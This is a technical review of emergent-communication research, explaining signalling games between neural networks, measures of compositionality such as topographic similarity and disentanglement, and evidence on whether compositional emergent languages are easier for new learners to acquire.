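# Why learners favour compositional languages in emergent-communication experiments

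## The communication game and the measures of compositionality

In emergent communication, a field of machine learning, researchers train two neural networks on a task that neither can do alone. One network sends the other short strings of arbitrary symbols, and the researchers then study what the strings have come to mean. The networks develop their own code, because researchers give them no vocabulary or grammar. They start with random weights, so their first messages are random too, as Galke and Raviv (2024) note in their review *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks*. The mapping from inputs to messages that the pair learns is called an emergent language.

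Much of the field asks whether emergent languages are compositional, meaning that each part of a message stands for one part of the meaning, roughly as "red" and "circle" do in "red circle". Someone who knows the parts of a compositional language can work out new combinations of them. In *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020) found that new networks learn the more compositional emergent languages faster and apply them better to unfamiliar inputs. However, the networks that had developed a language could handle unfamiliar inputs whether or not it was compositional. It is not obvious why compositionality seems to help new learners but makes no visible difference to the original networks.

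### How the game works

The game descends from one that the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969. One player knows the state of the world, the other has to act on it, and they win or lose together. In the version that Chaabouni and colleagues use, a round goes like this:

1. A program draws an input, say a blue circle. Every input has the same attributes (colour, shape), and each attribute takes one of a fixed number of values (blue, red, green).
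2. The first network, the sender, receives the input and outputs a message: a fixed number of symbols, one after another, from a fixed vocabulary. At the start of training the symbols mean nothing.
3. The second network, the receiver, gets the message and nothing else. It outputs a guess at the value of every attribute.
4. The round succeeds if the guess matches the input on all attributes.

The setting that Chaabouni and colleagues examine most closely has two attributes with 100 values each, which gives 10,000 inputs. Each message is three symbols from a vocabulary of 100, which gives a million possible messages. There must be at least as many possible messages as inputs, or some inputs will have to share a message.

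In the other common version, the receiver chooses among candidate objects instead of reconstructing the sender's object. In *Compositional Languages Emerge in a Neural Iterated Learning Model* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2020), the receiver gets the message and between 2 and 30 candidates, one of which is the sender's object. Both networks get a reward of 1 if the receiver picks the right one and 0 otherwise. *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* (Anand, Chandrasekaran and Chaitanya, 2026) treats the two versions as ends of one scale, because picking is the same as reconstructing once the candidates include every possible object.

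When there are few candidates, the receiver can pick the right one from a partial description. If the choice is between a blue box and a red circle, a message that conveys only colour is enough. Anand and colleagues report that, in a game with eight candidates where the objects are strings of four letters, a receiver that cannot tell which symbols stand for which letters, but uses the fact that repeated letters produce repeated blocks in the message, would be right 59 per cent of the time. Random guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time. A good score at picking is therefore weaker evidence of a complete code than the same score at reconstruction. Chaabouni and colleagues preferred reconstruction partly because the languages that arise in the picking game depend on how many distractors there are and which ones.

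Discrete symbols make the networks difficult to train. Networks normally learn by backpropagation, which calculates how a tiny change in each weight would change the error and adjusts the weights accordingly. But a tiny change in the sender's weights usually leaves the symbol unchanged and occasionally flips it to a different one, so there is no slope to follow from the receiver's error back to the sender.

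Chaabouni and colleagues deal with this by training the two networks differently. The receiver learns by ordinary backpropagation, since the message is just an input to it. The sender learns by a reinforcement-learning method called REINFORCE. It samples a message from its output probabilities, and after the round, the training procedure makes that message more probable if the result was better than a running average and less probable if it was worse. A small bonus for spread-out probabilities keeps the sender from settling on one code too early. A common alternative, Gumbel-Softmax, replaces the discrete choice of symbol with a smooth approximation during training, so that the error signal can pass through. Ren and colleagues use REINFORCE for both networks when the pair plays together.

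Neither method includes a term for structure, so a sender gets the same reward for an unstructured code that its receiver has learned to decode as for a structured one.

### The smallest case

In an appendix, Ren and colleagues work through an example small enough to check by hand. It has four objects (blue box, red box, blue circle, red circle) and four messages (aa, ab, ba, bb). Each object can go with any of the four messages, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 possible languages.

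In 24 of these languages, which Ren and colleagues call unambiguous, each object has its own message. Eight of the 24 are compositional. One of the eight writes blue box as aa, red box as ba, blue circle as ab and red circle as bb. The first letter gives the colour (a for blue, b for red) and the second gives the shape (a for box, b for circle). There are eight because a compositional language involves three choices with two options each: which position carries colour, which letter means blue, and which letter means box.

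The remaining 16 unambiguous languages are holistic, meaning that every object has its own message but the letters do not consistently stand for parts of the meaning. In the appendix's example, blue box is ba, red box is aa, blue circle is ab and red circle is bb. The first letter is b for the blue box and the red circle and a for the other two objects, so it matches neither colour nor shape. The second letter is a for boxes and b for circles, so it gives the shape on its own, but identifying the colour requires both letters.

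In all 16, one letter encodes a single attribute and the other depends on both, because two letters and two positions allow nothing more complicated. Smith, Tamariz and Kirby (2013), in *Linguistic structure is an evolutionary trade-off between simplicity and expressivity*, faced the same limit with the same 256 languages. They got round it by requiring the first attribute to go in the first position, which gives 4 compositional languages, 8 intermediate ones and 12 holistic ones. Ren and colleagues would count Smith and colleagues' printed example of a holistic language as compositional, since it only puts the two attributes in the opposite order.

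Four languages are degenerate, giving every object the same message. The other 228 are partly ambiguous, such as one that uses aa for anything blue and bb for anything red, regardless of shape.

The working definition of "compositional" here is narrower than the one linguists use. The textbook definition requires only that the meaning of a whole follow from the meanings of its parts and the rules for combining them. Kharitonov and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality*, object that this is too general to be useful, because even very opaque codes satisfy it. The holistic example satisfies it, since there is a rule that recovers colour from its two letters. Kharitonov and Baroni instead define "naïve" compositionality, which requires each symbol to refer to only one input element, whatever other symbols appear beside it. They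 concede that this definition suits only meanings that are bundles of independent attributes, but all the meanings in these games are of that kind.

Compositional languages make up 1 in 32 of the miniature world's languages and a third of the unambiguous ones, but the proportion falls rapidly as the world grows. With three colours, three shapes and three letters, the formulas in the same appendix give 362,880 unambiguous languages, of which 72 are compositional, or 1 in 5,040. With eight of each, the scale of Ren and colleagues' own experiments, about 3.3 billion of roughly 10<sup>89</sup> unambiguous languages are compositional. If training picked an unambiguous language at random, it would almost certainly never pick a compositional one. Training does not pick at random, but these counts mean that chance alone cannot explain a strongly compositional language.

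### Three measures

Real emergent languages are rarely purely one thing or the other, so researchers need a score. The oldest and most common is topographic similarity. The idea behind it goes back to work such as that of Brighton and Kirby, in *Understanding Linguistic Evolution by Visualizing the Emergence of Topographic Mappings*, who observed in 2006 that in language nearby meanings tend to go with nearby signals. To compute it, take every pair of inputs, measure how different the two inputs are and how different their two messages are, and correlate the two lists:

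$$\text{topsim} = \rho\big(d(x_i, x_k),\; d(m_i, m_k)\big) \quad \text{over all pairs } i \neq k$$

Here ρ is the Spearman rank correlation, which has a maximum of 1. The distance between two inputs x is usually the number of attributes on which they differ, and the distance between two messages m is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other.

For the miniature world there are only six pairs.

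| Pair of objects | Attributes that differ | Edits, compositional example | Edits, holistic example |
|---|---|---|---|
| blue box, red box | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| blue box, blue circle | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| blue box, red circle | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| red box, blue circle | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| red box, red circle | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| blue circle, red circle | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the compositional language the two distances agree on every row, so the correlation is 1. In the holistic language both columns have a mean of 4/3. The products of the two columns' deviations from that mean add up to −2/3, and the squared deviations in each column add up to 4/3, so the correlation is −2/3 divided by 4/3, or −0.5. Ranking the distances first gives the same result, because each column has only two distinct values. Ren and colleagues' table lists 0.5 for this language, which has the wrong sign.

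All 16 holistic languages score the same −0.5. Any unambiguous language here has exactly two pairs of messages that are two edits apart. In a compositional language, those messages describe the two pairs of objects that differ in every attribute. In a holistic language, they describe objects that differ in only one. A holistic code therefore reverses the distances in this tiny space. In larger spaces, an arbitrary lookup table scores close to 0, as Anand and colleagues note.

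Chaabouni and colleagues added two stricter measures. Positional disentanglement checks whether each message position carries information about a single attribute:

$$\text{posdis} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L} \frac{I(s_j; a_1^j) - I(s_j; a_2^j)}{H(s_j)}$$

L is the message length and s<sub>j</sub> is the symbol in position j. I is mutual information, the number of bits the symbol reveals about an attribute, and H is entropy, which measures in bits how much the symbol varies. For each position, a<sub>1</sub> is the attribute the symbol reveals most about and a<sub>2</sub> is the one it reveals second most about. The score is the difference between these two amounts of information, divided by the symbol's entropy and averaged over positions. Positions where the symbol never varies do not count.

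In the compositional example, the first letter carries one bit of information about colour and none about shape, and its entropy is one bit, so its term is (1 − 0)/1 = 1. The second letter does the same for shape, so the average is 1. In the holistic example, the first letter carries no information about colour or shape taken alone, so its term is 0. Among the blue objects it is b once and a once, and likewise among the red objects, the boxes and the circles. The second letter reveals shape completely, so its term is 1 and the average is 0.5. The other 15 holistic languages also average 0.5, since in each of them one letter fully reveals one attribute and the other reveals nothing about either attribute taken alone.

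Bag-of-symbols disentanglement drops position and looks at counts:

$$\text{bosdis} = \frac{1}{V}\sum_{j=1}^{V} \frac{I(n_j; a_1^j) - I(n_j; a_2^j)}{H(n_j)}$$

V is the size of the vocabulary and n<sub>j</sub> is how often symbol j occurs in a message. This measure suits languages in which the order of symbols does not change the meaning, as with "cats and dogs" and "dogs and cats".

Bag-of-symbols disentanglement does badly on the miniature world. In the compositional example, the number of a's in a message gives half a bit of information about colour and half a bit about shape, so the gap is 0 and so is the score. The holistic example scores higher, at 0.33, despite having no consistent structure, purely because the compositional language uses the same two letters for both attributes. Gilberti, Storks and Dai (2025), in *Discovering Properties of Inflectional Morphology in Neural Emergent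 Communication*, explain that languages with a small alphabet have to reuse letters, so their bag-of-symbols disentanglement should be low however orderly they are.

The colour-only language, aa for blue and bb for red, scores 1 on both disentanglement measures and 0.5 on topographic similarity, well above the holistic language, even though its messages don't distinguish boxes from circles. None of the measures shows whether a language is useful. They make sense only for pairs that already play the game well, so Chaabouni and colleagues compare languages only from runs that succeeded on the training inputs.

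### Where the measures disagree

To show how much the measures can differ, Chaabouni and colleagues constructed three small languages for inputs with two attributes of four values each. Each message has three symbols from a vocabulary of eight, and every input has its own message.

| Language | How it expresses the two attributes | Topographic similarity | Positional disentanglement | Bag-of-symbols disentanglement |
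|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language 1 | Positions 1 and 2 jointly spell the first attribute, position 3 gives the second | 0.82 | 1 | 0.42 |
| Language 2 | Position 1 gives the first attribute; the second is in position 3, except that for one value of the first attribute it spreads over positions 2 and 3 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.13 |
| Language 3 | Four symbols serve only the first attribute and four only the second, in varying order | 0.75 | 0.43 | 1 |

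Languages 2 and 3 have the same topographic similarity, but one relies on the position of symbols and the other on which symbols appear. Language 1 is completely regular, but its topographic similarity is below 1 because it uses two symbols for one attribute, so changing that attribute sometimes takes one edit and sometimes two.

Even a flawless positional code can score well below 1 on topographic similarity. Anand and colleagues consider one in which each of four letters has its own block of three binary symbols, and its topographic similarity is 0.497. The code that their two language models developed scored 0.472, which is close to what was achievable, so they report the ratio of the two scores. They also consider a code that reads the whole object as a number in base six and writes that number in binary. This code follows an exact rule, but its positional disentanglement is only 0.329.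 The low score could be seen as a failure of the measure, but it is correct under the definition used here, because the code has no separable parts.

Across all the successful runs in Chaabouni and colleagues' simulations, the measures correlated only weakly, at 0.08 for topographic similarity and positional disentanglement, 0.38 for topographic similarity and bag-of-symbols disentanglement, and 0.31 for the two disentanglement scores. Topographic similarity and bag-of-symbols disentanglement also fell as the number of possible messages grew, so comparing languages with different message lengths or vocabularies can mislead. Synonyms or free word order can also lower a language's topographic similarity, and free word order lowers positional disentanglement too, as the 0.43 for Language 3 shows. Natural languages have plenty of synonyms and free word order, and other researchers have since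 built measures that allow for them.

### What "easier to learn" can mean

Testing whether compositional languages are easier to learn requires a learner and a measure of how easily it learns. The learner is a newly initialised network that had no part in forming the language. Researchers usually freeze the trained sender, so that its language no longer changes, and train a new receiver on its messages. Ease of learning can be measured in any of three ways.

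One measure is learning speed on the training inputs. Kharitonov and Baroni count the epochs (passes through the training data) until a receiver makes no errors on them. Gilberti and colleagues count epochs until accuracy passes 99 per cent. Chaabouni and colleagues use the area under the curve of training accuracy against epochs, so early progress raises the score even if the last few errors take a long time to disappear.

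Final accuracy is how well the learner does, once training stops, on the inputs it trained on. With plenty of training, languages often reach similar final accuracy because the networks in these experiments have, as Galke and Raviv put it, enough capacity to memorise even unstructured mappings. If training stops early, a language that is learned more slowly will end up with lower final accuracy, so the difference reflects learning speed.

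Generalisation is success on new combinations of attribute values that each appeared in training. Chaabouni and colleagues set aside 10 per cent of inputs to test this. For example, a learner might see blue triangles and red circles in training, then be tested on blue circles.

Final training accuracy, learning speed and generalisation can give very different comparisons of the same languages. Kharitonov and Baroni trained receivers on two hand-written languages for inputs with two attributes of 31 values each. One language was compositional, and in the other both symbols were needed to decode either attribute. When the task was to recover the input, LSTM receivers, a common type of recurrent network, reached perfect training accuracy on both languages, after about 5 epochs on the compositional one and about 20 on the other. On new combinations of values, they scored 97 per cent with the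 compositional language and 8 per cent with the other.

"Generalisation" can also refer to either the original pair or a new receiver. When the original sender and receiver handle a new combination, the sender has to produce a message it has never sent and the receiver has to decode it, but they have adapted to each other throughout training. A new receiver handling a new combination has had only the frozen sender's messages to learn from. The finding that agents generalise without compositional languages concerns the original pairs, while the advantage of compositional languages concerns new learners.

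Ren and colleagues also train new senders to reproduce a language from pairs of objects and messages. Learning to send is harder in one respect, because a sender has to get every symbol right, while a receiver only has to tell the messages apart well enough to recover the object.

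## Chaabouni and colleagues' test of new learners

Compositionality had made no visible difference to how well the original pairs handled new inputs. This puzzled Chaabouni and colleagues, because human languages are full of compositional structure. If networks can describe new things without it, it presumably helps with something else. The researchers had found the less compositional languages very hard to decipher by hand and guessed that a network learning one from scratch would struggle too, so they tested this on new receivers.

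### The design

The frozen-sender method comes from Li and Bowling's *Ease-of-Teaching and Language Structure from Emergent Communication* (2019). They taught a hand-made compositional language and scrambled versions of it to 30 new receivers, which learned the compositional one much faster. Chaabouni and colleagues wanted to know whether the same holds for languages that networks have developed themselves, which are compositional only to some degree. They proceeded as follows:

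1. They used inputs with two attributes of 100 values each. For each of twelve message formats, with 3 to 12 symbols per message and a vocabulary of 50 or 100, they trained 30 pairs from different random weights.
2. They kept the pairs that scored at least 0.80 on the 10 per cent of inputs held out of training.
3. They froze each remaining sender, discarded its receiver and trained a new receiver on the sender's messages. They did this three times per sender for each of three receiver architectures.
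4. They recorded each new receiver's learning speed (the area under its training curve) and, once it had mastered the training inputs, tested it on the held-out ones.
5. They correlated the new receivers' results with the compositionality scores of the languages.

One of the three architectures was the original receiver's, a gated recurrent unit (GRU) that reads a message one symbol at a time and updates a memory of 500 numbers. Another was a GRU with a memory of only 50 numbers. The third was a feed-forward network, which takes in the whole message at once and has separate weights for each symbol in each position. Using three architectures allowed Chaabouni and colleagues to check that any advantage was not limited to the kind of network that had helped to shape the language. They could not get transformers, the architecture behind today's large language models, to play the game successfully,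 so they have no results for those.

Galke and Raviv complain that studies in this line, including this one, did not test learnability "in a purely supervised fashion". The complaint is hard to sustain for receivers, because a receiver paired with a frozen sender learns from the right answers, which is ordinary supervised learning. It holds for senders, because the experiment did not include training a new network to produce an existing language.

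### Results for three-symbol messages

The main results are for messages of three symbols from a vocabulary of 100. The figures are Spearman rank correlations.

| New receivers' result | Compositionality measure | GRU, 500 units | GRU, 50 units | Feed-forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning speed | Positional disentanglement | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| Learning speed | Bag-of-symbols disentanglement | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.33 |
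| Learning speed | Topographic similarity | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| Generalisation | Positional disentanglement | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Generalisation | Bag-of-symbols disentanglement | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Generalisation | Topographic similarity | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

All 18 correlations are positive and significant at the 1 per cent level. For receivers built like the original one, the languages' ranking by compositionality nearly matches their ranking by how fast new receivers learned them. The correlation is weaker for the small GRU and weaker still for the feed-forward network's learning speed.

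Chaabouni and colleagues tested new receivers on 1,000 held-out inputs only after each had mastered the 9,000 training inputs. Although these receivers had learned the training inputs equally well, the ones with a more compositional language tended to do better on the held-out inputs. This pattern did not appear among the original receivers, which had been trained together with the same senders.

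Chaabouni and colleagues report only correlations here, which do not show how large the advantage is. A correlation of 0.87 could arise whether new receivers learned the most compositional language in half the time they needed for the least compositional one or in 1 per cent less time, as long as the order was right. Hand-written languages such as Kharitonov and Baroni's give a sense of scale, since the compositional one took about a quarter of the time to learn, but those languages differ far more in structure than the ones that emerge in training.

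### Results for other message formats

The appendix gives the same analysis for all twelve formats. These are the correlations with positional disentanglement, with a dash for any that were not significant at the 1 per cent level.

| Vocabulary | Symbols per message | Speed, GRU 500 | Speed, GRU 50 | Speed, feed-forward | Generalisation, GRU 500 | Generalisation, GRU 50 | Generalisation, feed-forward |
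|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| 50 | 4 | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.73 | – | 0.50 |
| 50 | 6 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| 50 | 8 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| 50 | 10 | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.39 | – | 0.44 |
| 50 | 12 | – | – | – | – | −0.28 | – |
| 100 | 3 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 4 | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.82 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
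| 100 | 6 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 8 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 12 | 0.39 | – | 0.27 | 0.38 | – | 0.34 |

For messages of up to eight symbols, the 500-unit GRU's learning speed correlates strongly with positional disentanglement, at 0.73 or more in all eight formats. The feed-forward network's correlation of 0.35 in the main results is one of its lowest, and its correlation reaches 0.80 with six-symbol messages.

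The link weakens as messages get longer. At ten symbols, the correlation drops to 0.51 with the smaller vocabulary but stays at 0.85 with the larger one. At twelve symbols, it disappears with the smaller vocabulary and is weak with the larger one. The other two measures remain somewhat more strongly correlated with learning speed, at 0.69 and 0.67 for the 500-unit GRU with twelve symbols and a vocabulary of 100. Across all three measures, the appendix lists 216 correlations, of which 25 are not significant. The two twelve-symbol formats account for 21 of those 25.

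Chaabouni and colleagues note that the correlations are higher for shorter messages and larger receivers, but they don't explain why. One possibility is that topographic similarity and bag-of-symbols disentanglement fall as the number of possible messages grows. If all the languages in a format have low scores, there is little variation to correlate with the learners' results. Another is that twelve symbols are far more than a sender needs to tell 10,000 inputs apart, so it can repeat itself, and a receiver may get enough clues even from a tangled message. Neither idea explains why the correlations are stronger with the vocabulary of 100, which allows several thousand times as many twelve-symbol messages as the vocabulary of 50.

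The averages at the foot of the appendix table slightly overstate the result. They match the rows above them only if one leaves out the formats with no significant correlation. Counting those formats as zero would lower the average correlation between the small GRU's generalisation and positional disentanglement from 0.42 to about 0.31, and the 500-unit GRU's average for learning speed from 0.75 to 0.69.

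The single negative correlation, −0.28, probably means very little. In a standard two-sided test at the 1 per cent level, a correlation must be about 0.46 to be significant with 30 data points, and about 0.27 with 90. The weakest correlations that Chaabouni and colleagues mark as significant are 0.27, so they must have entered each new receiver as a separate data point, even though the three receivers that share a sender also share one language and one compositionality score. With at most 30 languages, chance could easily produce a correlation of −0.28. It could also produce the weak positive correlations, including the feed-forward network's 0.35 in the main results, though averaging the three receivers for each sender would remove some noise and might raise that figure. The correlations around 0.8 are significant whichever way the data points are counted.

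### The usual question in reverse

Researchers had long connected compositionality with the transmission of languages, but they mostly imposed transmission and then looked for compositionality. In iterated learning, each generation learns the language from the previous generation's output, and the standard finding, in both people and simulations, is that the language becomes more structured. Neural versions appeared shortly before the 2020 experiment. Li and Bowling replaced the receiver at intervals during training, and the sender's language became more structured. Cogswell, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Emergence of Compositional Language with Deep Generational Transmission*, replaced agents in a population and reported a similar effect.

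Chaabouni and colleagues imposed no transmission while the languages formed. Each original pair trained together throughout, and nothing rewarded a sender for being easy for anyone else to understand. Within a format, the languages differed because of random starting weights and random sampling. The researchers introduced new learners only afterwards, to test whether the languages that happened to be more compositional were also easier to learn.

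The two questions are related, since easier learning is the most obvious reason why repeated transmission would favour structure. But if transmission creates compositionality, a language needs many generations of learners to become compositional. Chaabouni and colleagues propose instead that compositionality can arise by chance or for some unrelated reason, and then helps the language to spread.

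Chaabouni and colleagues say their experiment "reversed the arrow of causality". The experiment does not support this claim, because they did not cause any language to be compositional.

### What the correlations leave open

Each language in the analysis came from a separate training run, and the runs may have differed in more than compositionality. Some other property could both raise a language's score and make it easier for new learners. A recent experiment shows that properties other than compositionality can make a language easier to learn. In *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026) trained populations of agents to communicate with single-symbol messages, which have no parts and so cannot be compositional. They then added a new agent and counted the interactions it needed to reach 95 per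 cent success as a receiver. The new agent needed about 10,000 on average when the population's training put no weight on imitating one another, and fewer than 5,000 when it put a lot of weight on imitation. They attribute the difference to agents using fewer symbols and using them more consistently.

Something similar could be happening in the 2020 languages. Chaabouni and colleagues analysed two of them in detail, and the one with a positional disentanglement of 0.70 used slightly fewer symbols (91, 96 and 98 of the 100 available in its three positions) than the one with 0.05 (99, 99 and 100). The gap is small and two languages are too few to establish a pattern, but the correlations do not rule out this kind of explanation. Experiments with hand-written languages can rule it out, because the researcher changes the structure and holds the rest fixed.

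It seems unlikely that the result arose because some pairs simply trained better, making their senders both more compositional and clearer to everyone. Such a difference would probably have also shown up in how well the original pairs generalised, but within almost every format, generalisation had no significant correlation with compositionality. Cheng, Rita and Poibeau (2023), in *On the Correspondence between Compositionality and Imitation in Emergent Neural Communication*, checked a similar worry with 30 new languages. The original pair's communication accuracy predicted how fast new networks learned its language, with a correlation of 0.53 for new receivers, but topographic similarity predicted it better, at 0.75.

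The 0.80 threshold is justified because a sender that breaks down on new inputs sends messages that no receiver could decode, and the failure would be wrongly attributed to the learner. It formally limits the result to languages whose original pairs generalised, but it probably excluded few of them. Thirty senders with three receivers each supply at most 90 data points, and the formats with significant correlations of 0.27 must have had close to that many. Cheng and colleagues applied no such threshold. Although their original pairs got only 57 per cent of new combinations right on average, more compositional languages were still quicker to learn.

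#### Which kind of structure helps

The table of main results has almost identical rows for the three measures, although positional disentanglement and topographic similarity hardly correlated across all of the paper's successful runs. They must agree much more within this one format, because two rankings that each correlate at 0.87 with a third must correlate with each other at 0.51 or higher (0.87² − (1 − 0.87²) ≈ 0.51). Languages that scored well on one measure therefore mostly scored well on the other, so these runs can't show whether new receivers benefit from each position having its own role, from each symbol having a fixed meaning wherever it stands, or from a looser tendency for similar inputs to get similar messages. Chaabouni and colleagues write that they were disappointed not to find clearer differences between the measures.

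The appendix results are also inconclusive. Positional disentanglement predicts less well than the other two measures at twelve symbols, but no measure is consistently the best predictor. Cheng and colleagues found a clearer difference, using inputs with six attributes of ten values and messages of ten symbols from a vocabulary of ten. For new receivers trained by supervised learning, learning speed correlated at 0.75 with topographic similarity, 0.81 with bag-of-symbols disentanglement and 0.17 (not significant) with positional disentanglement. In their game, at least, how easy a language was to learn did not depend on each position having a fixed role.

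#### How compositional the languages were

None of the languages in the 2020 study was close to fully compositional. In the main format, the languages whose original pairs got more than 98 per cent of new inputs right scored 0.02 to 0.72 on positional disentanglement, 0.03 to 0.40 on bag-of-symbols disentanglement and 0.11 to 0.64 on topographic similarity, where the maximum for each is 1. The study therefore found that *somewhat* compositional languages are easier to learn than barely compositional ones.

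The trend may extend to perfectly compositional languages, making them the easiest of all to learn, and Li and Bowling's results with hand-written languages point that way. But *Emergence of Numeric Concepts in Multi-Agent Autonomous Communication* (2019) reports a counterexample. In a reconstruction game, new receivers learned the languages that networks had developed faster than either a compositional language or a holistic one. When receivers instead picked from candidates, the emergent languages and a two-symbol compositional language were about equally easy to learn, though the emergent ones still had lower training error. Emergent languages may suit other networks in ways that none of the three measures captures.

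#### The shape of the receiver

Chaabouni and colleagues designed the receiver to predict the two attributes separately. Its last layer produces 100 probabilities for each attribute, one per possible value, and training corrects each set on its own. A language that has a different symbol for each attribute therefore suits this receiver very well.

A receiver with a separate output for each of the 10,000 inputs would have no attributes in its output layer. It could not generalise at all, because training would never have reinforced the outputs for the held-out inputs. The generalisation result therefore depends on the researchers' choice of output layer, which they made before any language existed. This experiment cannot show whether the advantage in learning speed also depends on that choice, because all three architectures had the same output layer.

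### The "survive and thrive" hypothesis

Chaabouni and colleagues hypothesise from these results that, as languages evolve, the need to generalise does not produce compositionality, but that if a language "does chance upon it, it will be more likely to survive and thrive". They compare compositionality to a "dominant" genetic feature, because it may appear by chance, like a random mutation, but then persists since languages that have it generalise and are easier to learn. They conclude that, in AI, encouraging compositionality while a language forms should make the language quickly usable by a wide community of agents, including agents with different architectures.

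The comparison with genetics is a little off. Chaabouni and colleagues describe an advantageous mutation, which spreads because its carriers leave more offspring. A dominant variant of a gene shows its effect even when an organism carries only one copy, but that alone doesn't make the variant more common. For a compositional language to spread like an advantageous mutation, it must be easier to learn, new speakers must inherit its compositionality, and competition must cause languages that are harder to learn to lose users.

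The 2020 experiment tested none of this. New receivers learned to understand a language but never produced one, so they could not pass it on, and Chaabouni and colleagues leave transmission over several generations to future work. Languages did not compete for learners either. Chaabouni and colleagues tested generalisation after the new receivers had mastered the training inputs, so the less compositional languages were also transmitted in the single round, but receivers learned them more slowly and did worse on new combinations.

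Cheng and colleagues later filled part of the gap by training new senders as well as new receivers to copy existing languages. Both learned the more compositional languages faster. For supervised senders, the correlation between topographic similarity and learning speed was 0.65. In another setup, close to a competition, a new sender saw each input with the messages that two to five trained senders would give for it, and had to learn from all of them at once.

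The outcome depended on how the new sender learned. With reinforcement learning, where it earned a reward for each symbol that matched, it mostly adopted the more compositional language. With supervised learning, it ended up with a roughly even mixture. Supervised learning penalises a network for giving a low probability to any message in its training data, so the safest course is to give some probability to every language. Reinforcement learning rewards any match, so a network can do well by settling on one language. Cheng and colleagues think it settles on the more compositional one because it learns to match that language soonest.

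This is better evidence for "survive and thrive" than the 2020 correlations, because here a more compositional language displaced a less compositional one. But the preference faded as the number of languages rose from two to five, and also when the training procedure pushed the new sender harder to explore. The languages also covered only a narrow range of compositionality, with topographic similarity between 0.26 and 0.43.

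The hypothesis also depends on compositionality arising by chance in the first place. Partial compositionality clearly does, but full compositionality did not appear in any of the 2020 runs. *Language Evolution with Deep Learning* (Rita, Michel and colleagues, 2024), a handbook chapter that shares two authors with the 2020 paper, says that it does not arise spontaneously in simple games of this sort. The chapter gives the older account of transmission, in which the regular arrival of new learners selects for more compositional languages because they are easier to learn. *Emergent Communication for Understanding Human Language Evolution* (Galke, Ram and Raviv, 2022) likewise treats ease of learning as the established part. It discusses three effects known from experiments with people: compositional languages are easier to learn, they help people to generalise, and larger groups develop more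 structured languages. It counts only the first as fully reproduced in neural networks at the time.

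## The view that compositional languages are easier because their parts recur

The 2020 correlations show that new receivers learn some languages faster than others, but not why. One explanation is that the advantage comes from the language itself, because a compositional language has few parts and each part occurs many times in the training data.

### Counting the associations

In Chaabouni and colleagues' main game, each input has two attributes with 100 possible values each, which makes 10,000 inputs. Their senders used three-symbol messages, but two symbols from a vocabulary of 100 are enough to tell the inputs apart. In a fully compositional two-symbol language, one position gives the first attribute and the other gives the second, so the receiver has to learn 200 associations, one for each symbol in each position. In a holistic language with no regularities, the receiver has to learn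 10,000 messages one by one.

The learner also gets far more evidence for each association in the compositional language. Holding out 10 per cent of the 10,000 inputs leaves 9,000 for training. Each attribute value occurs in 100 of the 10,000 inputs, so the learner sees each of the 200 associations about 90 times in one pass through the training data. A learner of the holistic language sees each training message only once per pass and never sees the 1,000 held-out messages.

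Recurring parts also help a learner generalise. Suppose a learner has memorised all 9,000 training pairs and knows that every input has its own message. If the language could be any one-to-one code, the 1,000 remaining messages could be matched to the 1,000 remaining inputs in 1,000! (1,000 factorial) ways, and a random assignment would get one right on average. If the learner also knows that the language is compositional, only one language fits the data. About 800 randomly chosen examples would usually be enough to work it out, because they would show every value of both attributes. The number of examples needed to reach a given accuracy, called the sample complexity, therefore depends on the number of attribute values for a compositional language and on the number of combinations for an arbitrary code.

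However, neural networks start training with no information about whether a language is compositional, and they have enough capacity to store 9,000 pairs as a lookup table. A lookup table would score perfectly in training but fail on everything new. Kharitonov and Baroni's receivers decoded almost all new combinations in a compositional language, so they can't have been using one. The counting argument doesn't explain why networks find the 200 associations when memorising the pairs would work just as well in training.

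### Description length

Part of the reason may be that networks tend towards solutions with short descriptions. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs something, is the standard way to make "short description" precise. Ren, Lavoie and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Compositional Generalization Using Iterated Learning and Simplicial Embeddings*, use it to compare codes for m attributes with v values each. To pick out one code from a set, it is enough to give its number in a list, which takes as many bits as the base-2 logarithm of the size of the set. For all one-to-one codes and for compositional codes, that gives

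$$\log_2\,(v^m)! \quad \text{and} \quad m \log_2 v! + \log_2 m!$$

In the miniature world of boxes and circles, it takes 4.6 bits to specify one of the 24 unambiguous languages and 3 bits to specify one of the 8 that are compositional. With 100 values for each of two attributes, the figures are about 118,500 and 1,050 bits, a ratio of 113.

Both figures are upper bounds, because a particular code may have a shorter description than its number in the list. But Ren, Lavoie and colleagues point out that most arbitrary codes can't have descriptions much shorter than their bound, because there are too few short descriptions to cover them all. The argument therefore applies to typical non-compositional codes but not to exceptions, such as an entangled code that follows a rule as short as a compositional code's.

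*A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations* (2025) makes a similar comparison for a sender and receiver. Describing a random code requires listing a message for every training input, while a compositional code requires only a string for every attribute value. In the 100-by-100 case, the random code takes 18,000 symbols to describe and the compositional one takes 200, a ratio of 90. Each part also recurs 90 times in training, so in this case the shorter description and the repetition are two measures of the same thing. The paper concludes that a receiver that does well in training on a simpler code should find it easier to do equally well on new inputs.

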